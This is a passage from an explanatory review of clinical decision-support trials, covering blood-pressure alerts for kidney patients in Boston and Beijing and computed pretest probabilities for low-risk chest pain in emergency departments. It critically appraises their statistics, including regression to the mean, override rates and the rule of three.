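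Doctors with the software prescribed recommended drugs more often, 7% against 5% (adjusted odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 1.13 to 1.72). Blood pressure control did not differ between the groups, and the overall proportion of patients with controlled pressure rose from 42% to 46%. The software had little to correct. Zoler (2008), in *Tool Helps Prompt Antihypertensive Prescribing*, reports from a conference that nearly 90% of the patients were already on drugs that fitted the guideline, though fewer than half had their pressure under control. Their doctors had mostly chosen suitable drugs but had not prescribed enough of them. Hicks drew the same conclusion at the conference, saying, "We may be better off focusing on intensification."

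*Improving Adherence to Guidelines for Hypertension Drug Prescribing* (2005), an earlier trial in Californian veterans' clinics, found an even sharper contrast between the effects on prescribing and on blood pressure. It enrolled 36 clinicians and 4,500 patients, and compared general guideline teaching with the same teaching plus a printed note at each visit stating whether that patient's drugs matched the guideline. The share of patients on guideline drugs rose by 10.9 percentage points with the notes and 3.8 without them, but blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients in both groups were taking an average of 2.0 blood pressure drugs at the end, about the same as at the start, so clinicians had switched drugs rather than added them. The switch may still have been worthwhile, since the guideline preferred those drugs for protecting the heart and kidneys, not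 for lowering pressure further. *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the subject of the next section, found that decision support can lower blood pressure.

### Inertia or good judgement?

Advising doctors to increase treatment does not guarantee that they will do so either. Crowley and colleagues studied what doctors did in the two drug-management groups of the later Durham trial, where conditions were close to ideal. Patients measured their blood pressure at home, and an alert went out when their two-week average was too high. A nurse then checked whether the patient was taking the tablets and passed the readings and the computed advice to one of two study doctors. Both doctors had time set aside for the task and had agreed on the targets beforehand.

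They still recommended more treatment after only 374 of the 922 alerts about patients who were taking their drugs (40.6%), and the change went ahead after 294 of these. The most common reason for not recommending more treatment was that the patient's blood pressure was acceptable. It averaged 135.3/76.7 in those cases, almost exactly at the systolic target of 135, compared with 143.2/80.6 where patients got more treatment. Each extra 1 mmHg of systolic pressure above the target raised the odds of more treatment by 14%.

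Patients whose doctors judged their pressure acceptable were also less likely to set off another alert (hazard ratio 0.69), and Crowley and colleagues suggest that apparent inertia may sometimes be good judgement. The comparison only weakly supports this, because these patients started with lower pressure and would probably have had fewer alerts whatever the doctors did. Nearly 72% of the decisions to accept the pressure were followed by another alert before the study ended. Still, leaving treatment unchanged is easier to justify at a pressure of 136 than at 157, the average at the start of the Tennessee trial, and a simple count of ignored alerts doesn't distinguish between the two.

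## Blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease

Chronic kidney disease is a lasting loss of kidney function or leakage of protein into the urine. It affects 8% to 16% of adults worldwide, and 60% to 90% of them also have high blood pressure, which damages the kidneys further. Two related families of drugs, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs), lower blood pressure and protect the kidneys. In 2024, Lipika Samal and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reported a trial of an alert that improved these patients' blood pressure. Most earlier software for such patients had not done so, according to their paper, *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*.

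### A hard stop on opening the chart

The trial ran in 15 primary care practices. Samal's team matched 174 clinicians in pairs (ten of the 174 were two-person teams who shared patients) and randomised one of each pair to the alert. Samal (2018) explains in the trial's registry entry, *Electronic Tools to Increase Recognition and Improve Primary Care Management for Hypertension*, that the team first grouped clinicians by how many kidney patients they had and by those patients' average blood pressure.

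When a clinician opened a patient's chart at a visit, the software checked for kidney disease (two abnormal test results at least 90 days apart) and high systolic pressure (at that visit and at least once in the previous two years). If the patient had both, an alert covered the chart and explained why it had appeared.

The alert also recommended a drug and a dose, depending on what the patient already took. For a patient on neither an ACE inhibitor nor an ARB, it suggested 5 mg of lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. For a patient already taking 5 mg, it suggested 10 mg. The boxes for ordering the drug and a blood test to check its effects on the kidneys were already ticked, but the box for requesting written advice from a kidney specialist was empty. The alert was a hard stop, meaning that the clinician could close it only by accepting it, postponing it to the next visit or overriding it with a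 reason. Clinicians in the alert group had also received an e-mail asking them to pledge to follow the advice or give a reason for not doing so. Control clinicians got an e-mail with a brief statement about kidney guidelines.

In the control group the software applied the same rule and logged every alert, but displayed nothing. This guarded against biased recruitment and let the researchers see what doctors did without an alert at visits where one would have appeared. The rule picked out 1,029 patients in the alert group and 997 in the control group. Their average age was about 75, and 85% were already on treatment for blood pressure.

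### A small fall in pressure

| | Alert shown | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Any recommended action at the visit | 49.9% | 34.6% |
| Order for an ACE inhibitor, ARB or thiazide at the visit | 24.8% | 10.0% |
| Mean systolic pressure at the start | 154.3 | 153.7 |
| Change in systolic pressure at 180 days | −14.6 | −11.7 |
| Below 140/90 at 180 days | 50.4% | 47.1% |

The alert more than doubled the share of patients who got a drug order at the visit, and it lowered systolic pressure by an extra 2.9 mm Hg. The published p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.9 mm Hg. About 80% of patients in each group had a reading at 180 days, so missing readings are less of a concern than in the Tennessee trial of alerts and letters.

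The share of patients with controlled pressure did not differ significantly, and Samal and colleagues write that it rose equally in both groups, but the results don't establish that. Pressures at 180 days were spread widely around an average close to 140, so lowering everyone's pressure by 2.9 mm Hg should bring roughly 6% of patients below the threshold for control. The trial found a gain of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points, which is compatible with both 6 and zero. Counting patients below a threshold throws away information, because it includes a fall from 141 to 139 but misses a much larger one from 170 to 145.

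*Intensive BP Lowering Cuts CV Events Regardless of CKD Status* (Steinzor, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 27 trials in which each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by 15%. Among people with kidney disease, that meant about 4.3 fewer events per 1,000 patients each year. If the benefit is proportional and the 2.9 mm Hg difference in pressure lasts, the alert would prevent about 1.2 events per 1,000 patients each year. The alert trial followed patients for only six months and was far too small to detect such an effect. Samal's team had also planned to compare kidney function and urine protein, but gave up because doctors had ordered kidney function tests for only 68% of patients and urine protein tests for 11%.

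The extra drug orders do not easily explain even this small fall in blood pressure. The share of patients with an order was only 14.8 percentage points higher in the alert group, so each extra order would have had to lower pressure by about 20 mm Hg to account for the whole fall. That is roughly twice what one blood pressure drug usually achieves, and some of the orders may have been refills at the same dose. Doctors may have changed treatment at later visits or used drugs that the table does not count. One wrote that he or she would increase Toprol, a beta blocker, instead. Chance may also have enlarged the difference. At the lower end of the confidence interval, each extra order would need to lower pressure by only 6 mm Hg, which is realistic.

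### The fall that came without an alert

Blood pressure in the control group fell by 11.7 mm Hg, although these patients' doctors saw no alert. Much of this fall was probably regression to the mean, as in the Tennessee trial, because the software selected many patients on a day when their reading was unusually high for them.

The size of the effect depends on how closely one reading predicts the next:

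expected next reading = population mean + r × (this reading − population mean)

Here r is the correlation between readings at two visits. Suppose the mean for all kidney patients in a clinic is 135 mm Hg and r is 0.5. A group that averages 154 when selected will then average 144.5 at the next visit, a fall of 9.5 mm Hg with no change in treatment. The weaker the correlation, the bigger the fall. The Boston software would have made the problem worse because it had to use the first reading of the visit, which is often falsely high.

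Ordinary care accounts for some of the control group's improvement too. One in ten of these patients got a relevant drug order at the visit, which might lower the group's average by about 1 mm Hg, and doctors will have prescribed more later. The 11.7 mm Hg fall cannot be divided between regression to the mean and treatment, but the comparison between groups does not require this, because both should have affected the two groups equally.

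Without a control group, a hospital would have credited the alert with the whole 14.6 mm Hg fall in blood pressure, five times its measured effect. The share of patients with controlled pressure would have been even more misleading. It rose from 0% to 50% with the alert, but also from 0% to 47% in the control group. Both groups started at 0% because the software selected only people with high readings. A recent trial of team-based care for low-income patients shows the same pattern, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Team-Based Intervention Strategy Worked to Reduce Systolic Blood Pressure in Trial Participants*. Systolic pressure fell by over 15 mm Hg with the programme and by about 9 with usual care.

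### Three in four alerts overridden or postponed

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 follow-up by Samal's group, describes what clinicians in the alert group did on screen. The alert fired 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times (about 60%) and postponed it 182 times (15%).

| Response | Times chosen | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
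| Will review chart | 188 | 15% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Other reason | 81 | 7% |
| Remind me next visit | 182 | 15% |

Accepting the alert added the ticked orders to a list that clinicians still had to sign, and they left most of these orders unsigned. They placed the blood test order in 28.2% of firings and signed about a third of those orders, so only 9% of firings led to a test signed through the alert. They signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start an ACE inhibitor, but only 12% of those to raise its dose and no requests for a specialist's advice.

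In the randomised comparison, drug orders at the same visits more than doubled, although the alert would seem to have failed judging by this log alone. The discrepancy is probably due to timing, because the alert appeared when the clinician opened the chart, often before any conversation with the patient. A doctor who sees a reading of 156 may click "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", talk to the patient, get 152 the second time and prescribe lisinopril from the ordinary order screen ten minutes later. This is logged as an override even though the alert had its intended effect.

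Some clinicians were also right not to follow the alert. Repeating the measurement is a sensible way to check whether a reading was high by chance, and nearly half of the control patients had blood pressure below 140/90 six months later without an alert. Other doctors typed in reasons that the software had missed, such as "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling caused by the drug) and "home BP excellent".

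An override rate can also make an alert look more effective than it is. Doctors in the control group took a recommended action for 34.6% of patients without a prompt. If they had seen the alert and it had made no difference, they could still have clicked "accept" for about a third of patients, and the hospital would have counted each click as a success. Because override rates only measure how clinicians respond to the message, a comparison group is needed to tell whether it changed their decisions.

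*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* counts some responses twice in this rate, because a clinician could place an order and choose an override reason in the same alert. There must have been at least 30 such cases, because clinicians placed about 350 orders for the blood test, but only 319 alerts were neither overridden nor postponed.

The log is more useful for finding faults in the design. One clinician wrote, in capitals, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in this hospital's software). Clinicians could postpone without giving a reason, so they may have used this to get round the hard stop, and in 18 cases they postponed again at the next visit. The alert also interrupted clinicians often for what it achieved. It led to drug orders for about 152 extra patients, or one for every eight times it fired.

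The hard stop may also have caused mistakes. Clinicians later cancelled eight of the drug orders and gave "error" as the reason. In four of these cases, clinicians appear to have signed the order by accident and the patient pointed out the mistake, as with the unexplained losartan described earlier. This count would not include patients who did not notice a mistake or simply took the tablets. But doctors also make prescribing errors without alerts, and the study has no figure for the control group. Four errors are a minor problem compared with the delays to necessary treatment that a hard stop caused in another trial.

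Samal and colleagues suggest that the ticked boxes, the required reason and the pledge may explain why their alert succeeded where others had failed. The trial cannot test this, because every clinician in the alert group received all three features. The log gives some reason to doubt that the ticked boxes helped, since clinicians rarely signed those orders. Samal's team also acknowledge that pointing out the kidney disease and the high pressure may have been enough on its own. They propose a future trial in which control doctors receive the diagnosis without the advice.

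### Training with and without software in Beijing

Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, tested decision-support software in a district of Beijing. They enrolled 3,390 patients with kidney disease and then randomised the 30 primary care centres that treated them. Kidney specialists trained the doctors in both groups, and 15 centres also got the software. Pop-ups warned about undiagnosed kidney disease, unsuitable drugs and severe complications, but doctors had to click to see advice to start a kidney-protecting drug.

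| | Training and software, before and after six months | Training alone, before and after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease diagnosis recorded | 59.8% to 81.2% | 48.6% to 76.5% |
| On an ACE inhibitor, ARB or similar drug | 46.0% to 61.3% | 44.2% to 59.7% |
| On an SGLT2 inhibitor (a newer kidney-protecting drug) | 15.2% to 24.3% | 13.8% to 22.1% |
| LDL cholesterol on target | 55.7% to 82.6% | 55.7% to 81.6% |
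| Blood pressure below 130/80 | 49.9% to 49.0% | 45.9% to 48.6% |

The measures in the first four rows improved in both groups, and the software had no detectable effect on any of them. If the district had installed the software everywhere and compared the figures before and after, the software would have seemed very effective.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the training. They may be right, since the gains were larger than the trend over the previous five years. But every centre received the training, so the evidence for its effect is a before-and-after comparison. The cholesterol figures also cover only patients who had a cholesterol test, and over a third of those who returned did not have one.

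Blood pressure control barely changed in either group, unlike in Boston. Regression to the mean would predict this, because the Beijing team selected patients for kidney disease, not high blood pressure. The patients' average pressure was already 127/74, so as a group they did not start with unusually high readings that would tend to fall on their own, and they had little need for more treatment.

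Doctors rarely used the passive advice, clicking on it 735 times in six months, or about twice a week in each centre. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier American tool that also did not interrupt doctors. In six months, 57 doctors clicked on it a total of 122 times, and it did not improve the monitoring of kidney disease. In interviews, the Beijing doctors explained that kidney-protecting drugs bring no benefit that patients soon notice, but could cause low blood pressure or worsen kidney function in the short term.

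Doctors liked the drug safety pop-ups better. Among patients with poor kidney function, 16.3% in the software group were on metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous for them, compared with 24.2% in the control group (p = 0.03). Use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys, was 5.2% in the software group and 8.3% in the control group (p = 0.02). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pop-ups reduced unsuitable prescribing. This is plausible but less certain than they suggest, because they compared prescribing only after the software was introduced, and the two groups of centres may have differed beforehand. The p-values also match those from a simple test that treats every patient as independent.

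The clicks in the Boston and Beijing trials support the idea that advice has to interrupt doctors to have any effect, but the trials also differed in many other ways that could explain their results. The Boston patients had far higher blood pressure, and control doctors in Boston got an e-mail, while those in Beijing got training from a specialist. The Beijing trial was due to continue for three years and count hospital admissions, but Zheng and colleagues dropped that plan after these results.

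### Dashboards and social needs

Two larger projects combined alerts with other tools. *Reducing ethnic and racial disparities by improving undertreatment, control, and engagement* (Lauffenburger, Khatib and Siddiqi, 2023) describes the design of REDUCE-BP, a trial in 24 clinics of a Chicago-area health system that aimed to improve blood pressure control and narrow the gaps between ethnic groups. When doctors in the intervention clinics logged in, they saw a dashboard that showed blood pressure control among their own patients by race and ethnicity and compared it with their colleagues' results. Inside a patient's chart, they got advice to increase treatment, a quick way to order home blood pressure monitoring, and help with social needs. The main outcome is the change in systolic pressure over 12 months.

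The trial finished in June 2024 with 49,210 patients, and its investigators posted results to the official registry a year later, according to Syfrah (2021), a website that copies and updates registry records. They do not appear to have published a paper on the results, so REDUCE-BP cannot yet be compared with the Boston trial. Lauffenburger and colleagues had expected just over 10,000 patients, but the extra patients add little information. At an intracluster correlation of 0.01, 10,000 patients in 24 clinics are equivalent to about 1,940 independent ones, and 49,210 are equivalent to about 2,290. That should still be enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 mm Hg.

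McGrath, Gold and colleagues tested prompts about patients' circumstances in *Social risk-informed decision support and blood pressure control* (2026). An alert appeared when an adult had no up-to-date screening for problems with food, housing or transport. Other tools appeared for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure or diabetes, and for those with either condition who missed at least half of their appointments. Six community clinics got the tools and 44 did not. Over 12 months, blood pressure control improved in both groups, but significantly more in the clinics with the tools. Blood sugar control did not differ between the groups.

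A doctor who learns that a patient cannot get to the clinic might arrange a phone call or a longer prescription, so an effect on blood pressure is believable. The effect would be more convincing if blood sugar had also improved, since missed visits and unaffordable food should affect both. The clinics varied widely in which parts of the tool they used, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The result also depends heavily on six clinics. Because the groups were so unequal, the 50 clinics provide only about as much information as 21 would if split evenly.

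## Showing emergency doctors a computed probability in low-risk chest pain

Researchers have tried software in emergency departments to help doctors decide that a patient with chest pain needs no more tests, whereas the blood-pressure alerts were meant to get doctors to do more. The main disease to rule out is acute coronary syndrome, a heart attack or unstable angina caused by suddenly reduced blood flow to the heart. Most people who come in with chest pain do not have it. *Risk stratification and role for additional diagnostic testing* classed as low-risk 86% of patients with normal results on a sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Only 0.4% of this low-risk group had a major cardiac event within 30 days, yet doctors often ordered further tests for them.

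One reason is fear of being sued. *Low-Risk Chest Pain Patients* (2013), a summary from Washington University's journal club for emergency doctors, cites American insurers' figures for 1985 to 2003, in which patients with chest pain accounted for over a quarter of all money paid in closed malpractice claims. Doctors may be sued for sending home someone having a heart attack, but rarely for ordering an unnecessary scan. Professional guidance has also encouraged testing. In 2010 the American Heart Association recommended a further test before discharge, such as a treadmill test or a heart scan, even for patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) and repeatedly normal blood tests.

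### Testing 1,000 patients at 2% risk

A stress test makes the heart work harder to reveal signs that part of it is short of blood. Doctors at Washington University worked through an example using stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart after exercise. Their accuracy figures imply a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 89.5% for coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each of two levels of risk.

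| | 5% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 20 |
| True positives | 41 | 17 |
| Missed cases | 9 | 3 |
| False positives | 100 | 103 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 29% | 14% |

At 2% risk, 120 patients test positive and 103 of them do not have the disease. Many of those 103 will then have coronary angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries and injects dye. *Stress Myocardial Perfusion Imaging in the Emergency Department* describes the same pattern in 220 real patients aged 23 to 40 who had stress tests in a chest pain unit. Six tested positive, and four of those results were false.

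A negative result does not achieve much either, because it only lowers a patient's risk from 2% to about 0.4%.

### The test threshold

The test threshold is the probability of disease below which testing does more harm than good. At the threshold, the benefit to patients whose disease the test finds exactly equals the harm to patients with false positives. If the test itself is harmless, that gives:

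p / (1 − p) = (false-positive rate × harm of a false positive) / (sensitivity × benefit of finding a case)

Here p is the threshold and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. In *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (2005), Kline, Johnson and colleagues used a fuller version of this formula, published by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980, to calculate a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome. They noted that patients who pass all the tests in a chest pain unit still have a 0.5% to 3.1% chance of acute coronary syndrome over the next 30 days. A patient whose probability is below 2% before testing is therefore about as safe as many patients whom doctors send home after all their tests are negative.

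The threshold depends on a value judgement. With the stress test above, a threshold of 2% implies that finding one case is worth about six false positives (103 divided by 17). A doctor who thought it was worth 50 would have a threshold of about 0.25%, and testing nearly everyone would be consistent with that view. When Washington University's doctors discussed how low a risk has to be before testing can stop, their answers ranged from 0% to 5%. Testing is also not useful when disease is very likely, because doctors would treat the patient whatever the result. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 paper on choosing laboratory tests, illustrates this with suspected heart attacks.

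To use a threshold, a doctor needs to know the patient's pretest probability, the chance of disease before the test. Jeffrey Kline, an emergency doctor in Charlotte, North Carolina, developed a computer program to supply it.

### Matching a patient to identical past patients

Kline's method is called attribute matching. It relies on a database of 14,796 people whom doctors in eight hospitals, seven of them American, had assessed for possible acute coronary syndrome, and whose outcomes over the next 30 days were known. From 70 recorded variables, a statistical procedure picked out eight that best predicted the disease:

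- age (under 35, 35 to 38, 39 to 50, or over 50)
- sex
- race (white or Asian, or neither)
- sweating with the symptoms
- known coronary artery disease
- chest pain that gets worse when the doctor presses on the chest
- ST depression on the ECG (a sign of poor blood supply)
- T-wave inversion on the ECG (another such sign)

The doctor enters the patient's age group, one of four, and seven two-way features, which together allow 4 × 2⁷ = 512 profiles. The program finds every past patient with exactly the same profile and calculates the proportion who had acute coronary syndrome. For a 41-year-old African-American woman with none of the other features, it finds 439 matching patients, 4 of whom had the disease, so her pretest probability is 0.9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so even with 439 matches her true risk might be above the threshold.

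The usual alternative to attribute matching is logistic regression, the type of weighted equation used in the clot model for children. In its simplest form, if sweating doubles the odds of disease, it doubles them for everyone. Attribute matching does not need that assumption, so sweating can matter more in an older man than in a young woman. Its disadvantage is that risk can jump abruptly between groups. In the 2005 data, a white man with no other warning features had a 4% risk at 50 and a 12% risk at 51, the same as at 80.

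Race could also determine whether a patient fell above or below the threshold. Men aged 39 to 50 with no other warning features had a risk of 4% if they were white or Asian and 1% otherwise. Part of this gap may reflect differences in treatment rather than biology. The definition of acute coronary syndrome included having a blocked artery opened or bypassed, so a group less likely to be offered these procedures would have seemed healthier than it was.

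Kline and colleagues compared their program with ACI-TIPI, an established regression equation, in 7,059 new patients. The program estimated a probability below 2% for 1,670 of them (24%), of whom 28 (1.7%) had acute coronary syndrome. ACI-TIPI estimated a probability below 2% for only 244, of whom 4 (1.6%) had the syndrome. ACI-TIPI was badly calibrated for these patients. Its median estimate was 24%, but only 8.5% had the syndrome. Better calibration would not have let ACI-TIPI identify as many patients at equally low risk, because the 1,600 patients it rated lowest had a 3.9% rate of the syndrome, more than twice the rate among the 1,670 whom the program put below 2%. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that ACI-TIPI uses different features and was not designed to rule out the syndrome in very low-risk patients, so the comparison does not show that matching is the better method.

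An average risk of 1.7% is also uncomfortably close to the threshold, and three of the 28 patients died. The program does not use troponin, although 12 of the 28 had a raised level in their first blood sample. Among patients with a computed probability below 2% and a normal first troponin, 1.0% had acute coronary syndrome. In *Troponin limit of detection plus cardiac risk stratification scores*, Datlow, Gray and colleagues later set out to test a similar combination, a pretest probability under 2% with one troponin too low to detect.

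### When few patients match

The 14,796 patients are divided among 512 profiles, an average of only 29 each. Common profiles have hundreds of patients, and rare ones have a handful or none. A ninth yes-or-no feature would describe patients better but halve the average number of matches.

Kline and colleagues considered an estimate stable only if it came from at least 50 matches. Of the new patients, 955 (13.5%) had fewer than 50 matches, and 13.1% of these 955 had acute coronary syndrome. This group accounted for a fifth of all cases of the syndrome, so the program was least useful for a group at above-average risk.

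In *Personalized risk stratification through attribute matching for clinical decision making*, Solbiati, Quinn and colleagues (2020) tried matching on a smaller database of 3,388 people who had fainted, using eight features with 384 possible profiles. Of these profiles, 131 had no patients, and 63% of the rest had fewer than ten. The program matched one new patient to six past patients, none of whom had come to serious harm, so the estimated risk was 0%, with a confidence interval reaching 39%. Another patient had three matches, one of whom had come to harm, so the estimated risk was 33%, with an interval from 6% to 79%.

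The C-statistic was 0.59 for matching and 0.74 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Regression works better with scarce data because it uses every patient in the database to estimate each weight. It also gives a probability for a profile nobody has ever had. Solbiati and colleagues consider this a weakness because doctors may trust that probability more than they should.

### The Charlotte trial

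Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients*, tested whether seeing the probability changes care. They enrolled 400 adults with chest pain at Carolinas Medical Center in Charlotte between October 2005 and September 2007. According to the Washington University journal club's appraisal of the trial, *Critical Review Form*, patients could join if the doctor had ordered a troponin test, the ECG machine's printed reading did not mention ischaemia or infarction, and the doctor said there was no definite plan to admit them.

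The doctor first wrote down a personal estimate of the patient's risk. A research coordinator then opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to a group. In the intervention group, the doctor and the patient both received a printout showing the computed probability as a number and a picture, with no recommendation. In the control group, nobody saw a printout, and the researchers did not compute the probability until more than 45 days later.

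Research staff collected the data and delivered the result, so the tool was certain to be used. If a hospital expects busy doctors to enter the eight items themselves, they might use it much less, as happened with the optional clot calculator in Cleveland. The same doctors could treat patients in both groups, so seeing the probabilities for some patients may have changed how they treated the control patients and narrowed the differences between the groups.

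| Outcome | Printout (184 patients) | No printout (185 patients) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or delayed acute coronary syndrome | 0 | 1 | See below |
| Imaging above 5 mSv with a negative result | 9% | 19% | 10.8 (3.8 to 18.0) |
| Admitted with no significant cardiovascular diagnosis | 5% | 11% | 6 (−0.2 to 11.0) |
| Readmitted within 7 days | 4% | 11% | 7 (2.5 to 13.2) |
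| "Very satisfied" with the doctor's explanation | 49% | 38% | 11 (0.9 to 21.0) |

The tests above 5 millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose, were nuclear heart scans, CT scans of the arteries and conventional angiography. About one patient in nine avoided a negative test of this kind. The difference in needless admissions could have been due to chance (P = 0.059), although MDedge's *Computerized Test Predicted Acute Coronary Syndrome in the ED*, a conference report, calls it significant. The median stay was 9.2 hours with the printout and 11.4 hours without it, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

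### Fewer scans but as many stress tests

According to Washington University, doctors ordered 129 stress tests in the printout group and 124 in the control group, or about two for every three patients in each. The fall in radiation therefore did not come from fewer tests. The printout group had 31 high-radiation tests and the control group had 47, so doctors must have ordered more tests without radiation in the printout group. The printout group also had 20 fewer negative high-radiation tests (16 against 36), partly because four more were positive (15 against 11).

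The journal club could see no reason why showing doctors a probability would change the kind of test they ordered but not the number. Perhaps a doctor who is reassured by a low figure, but still wants some test on record, picks a treadmill test instead of a nuclear scan. That would spare patients radiation, but it would not solve the problem of false positives, and the trial had set out to reduce unnecessary resource use more generally.

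The reviewers also object to the number of endpoints. The trial had five measures of efficacy, and if the printout had no effect, five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The imaging result (P = 0.004) remains significant after a strict correction for five tests, which requires P below 0.01. A bigger concern is how the investigators chose that measure. The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial for the Use of Pretest Probability to Reduce Unnecessary Testing*, lists acute coronary syndrome, return visits, satisfaction and charges as outcomes, and does not mention radiation. The entry also gives a sample size chosen to detect an 11.5-point difference in the percentage of patients sent home, which is not among the endpoints in the published abstract.

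The company behind the software sponsored the trial, according to the registry entry. According to a disclosure in an earlier paper on the method, Kline had applied for a patent related to attribute matching and owned stock in BreathQuant, which marketed the program. These interests add to the case for independent replication, though they do not make the results wrong.

The investigators excluded 31 patients after randomisation, 18 because of recent cocaine use and 13 because they left before their care was finished. Washington University points out that this breaks the intention-to-treat rule. The cocaine exclusions are harmless, since they depended on something that happened before randomisation and removed nine patients from each group. The patients who left are more worrying, because a printout showing a 1% risk might encourage someone to go home early. Six left in the printout group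 and seven in the control group, so there is no sign that it did, but one heart attack among those six would have changed the safety result.

### Why no missed cases is weak evidence of safety

Doctors missed no cases of acute coronary syndrome in the printout group and one in the control group, a patient with unstable angina who needed a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) 21 days after enrolment. Such small counts prove little about the true miss rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no missed cases in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After seeing none, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

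The printout could lead doctors to miss acute coronary syndrome in as many as 1.6% of patients (3/184), and a trial of 184 patients would still have about a 5% chance of finding no missed cases. Only about 2% of this group have the disease, so a miss rate of 1.6% would mean missing most of the cases. To show that the miss rate is below 0.5%, a trial would need about 600 patients without a single miss, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

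Even this is generous, because doctors could miss the disease only in the five patients in the printout group who had it. If each of those patients had a 45% chance of going home undiagnosed, doctors would still have a 5% chance of diagnosing all five.

Kline and colleagues correctly concluded that there was no evidence of more premature discharges, but this does not show that the printout was safe. Their abstract gives the confidence interval for the difference in missed cases as −2.8% to 15.0%, which looks like a misprint. A standard method gives a range from about 3 percentage points fewer missed cases with the printout to 1.5 more. If doctors normally miss 0.5%, a trial would need roughly 2,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point.

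### What did the printout add?

The doctors' and the computer's estimates both averaged 4%, which was too high, since 8 of the 369 patients (2.2%) had acute coronary syndrome. Doctor and computer may still have disagreed about individual patients, but an earlier study suggests that doctors could already identify those at lowest risk. In *Prospective Multicenter Study of Quantitative Pretest Probability Assessment*, Mitchell, Garvey and colleagues asked doctors in three emergency departments for written estimates on 1,114 patients before testing. The doctors put 293 patients at or below 2%, two of whom had the syndrome. Attribute matching put 304 at or below 2%, one of whom had it.

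If the doctors already knew the risk was low, the printout may have worked by helping them justify their decision. A computed figure in the patient's notes might be easier to defend in court than a hunch. The printout may also have influenced the patients, who also received it. Patients who see that 99 out of 100 similar people were fine may be happier to skip a scan and less likely to come back that week. This would fit the higher satisfaction and fewer readmissions, but the trial cannot separate an effect on patients from an effect on doctors. It would have needed a third group, in which patients saw their doctor's own estimate, to do so.

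Doctors in both groups wrote down an estimate of the risk, which may itself have influenced them. The trial therefore measured the printout's effect on doctors who had just thought carefully about the risk, and the effect might be larger on doctors who had not.

### Adding advice to the number

A later trial, *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability to reduce unnecessary medical radiation* (Kline, Jones and colleagues, 2014), gave doctors recommendations as well as probabilities. It randomised 550 adults with chest pain and shortness of breath in four emergency departments and had complete data for 541. Together, these symptoms can indicate pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) as well as acute coronary syndrome. The program estimated the probability of each disease separately.

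Grantome, a website that lists research grants, describes the advice planned for the printout. If the probabilities of acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism were both below 2.5%, the printout would recommend no further testing. If the probability of acute coronary syndrome was 2.5% to 5.5%, it would suggest troponin tests over two hours to rule it out. If the probability of pulmonary embolism was 2.5% to 7.5%, it would suggest a D-dimer blood test, which can make a CT scan unnecessary. Above these ranges, doctors could get advice to order imaging at once and consider starting anticoagulants, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessment of Acute Disease to Reduce Imaging Costs (QUAADRICs)*.

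| Outcome within 90 days | Probability and advice | Usual care | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 mSv to the chest, with no significant heart or lung diagnosis | 25% | 33% | 0.038 |
| Median radiation dose to the chest | 0.06 mSv | 0.34 mSv | 0.037 |
| Median cost of care | $934 | $1,275 | 0.018 |
| Adverse events | 11% | 16% | 0.06 |

This is better evidence than the Charlotte trial, because it comes from four hospitals and the investigators based the sample size on the radiation outcome. The result is still fragile. The confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from just above zero to about 16 points, and a few more scans in the intervention group would have made the difference non-significant. The median dose in the intervention group, 0.06 mSv, is about that of a chest X-ray, so the typical patient in that group had no high-dose scan. The 0.28 mSv difference between the groups'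 medians is trivial for any one person, and the benefit went to the 8 in 100 patients who avoided a large dose.

Adding advice did not obviously increase the effect. Needless high-dose imaging fell by 11 percentage points in Charlotte with the computed probability alone and by 8 points in this trial with advice added, but the intervals overlap widely and the patients differed.

Doctors in this setting seem to have had more to learn from the computed probability. Kline and Stubblefield (2013), in *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, analysed 840 patients with the same two symptoms in a multicentre study. Doctors' estimates of the risk of acute coronary syndrome averaged 17%, against the program's 4%, and had a lower C-statistic (0.64 against 0.78). Doctors in Charlotte had estimated 4%, and the difference may reflect how the researchers asked. The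 Charlotte doctors gave a percentage, while those in the later study marked a point on a line, where it is hard to distinguish 2% from 5%. The Charlotte trial also excluded patients the doctor definitely planned to admit.

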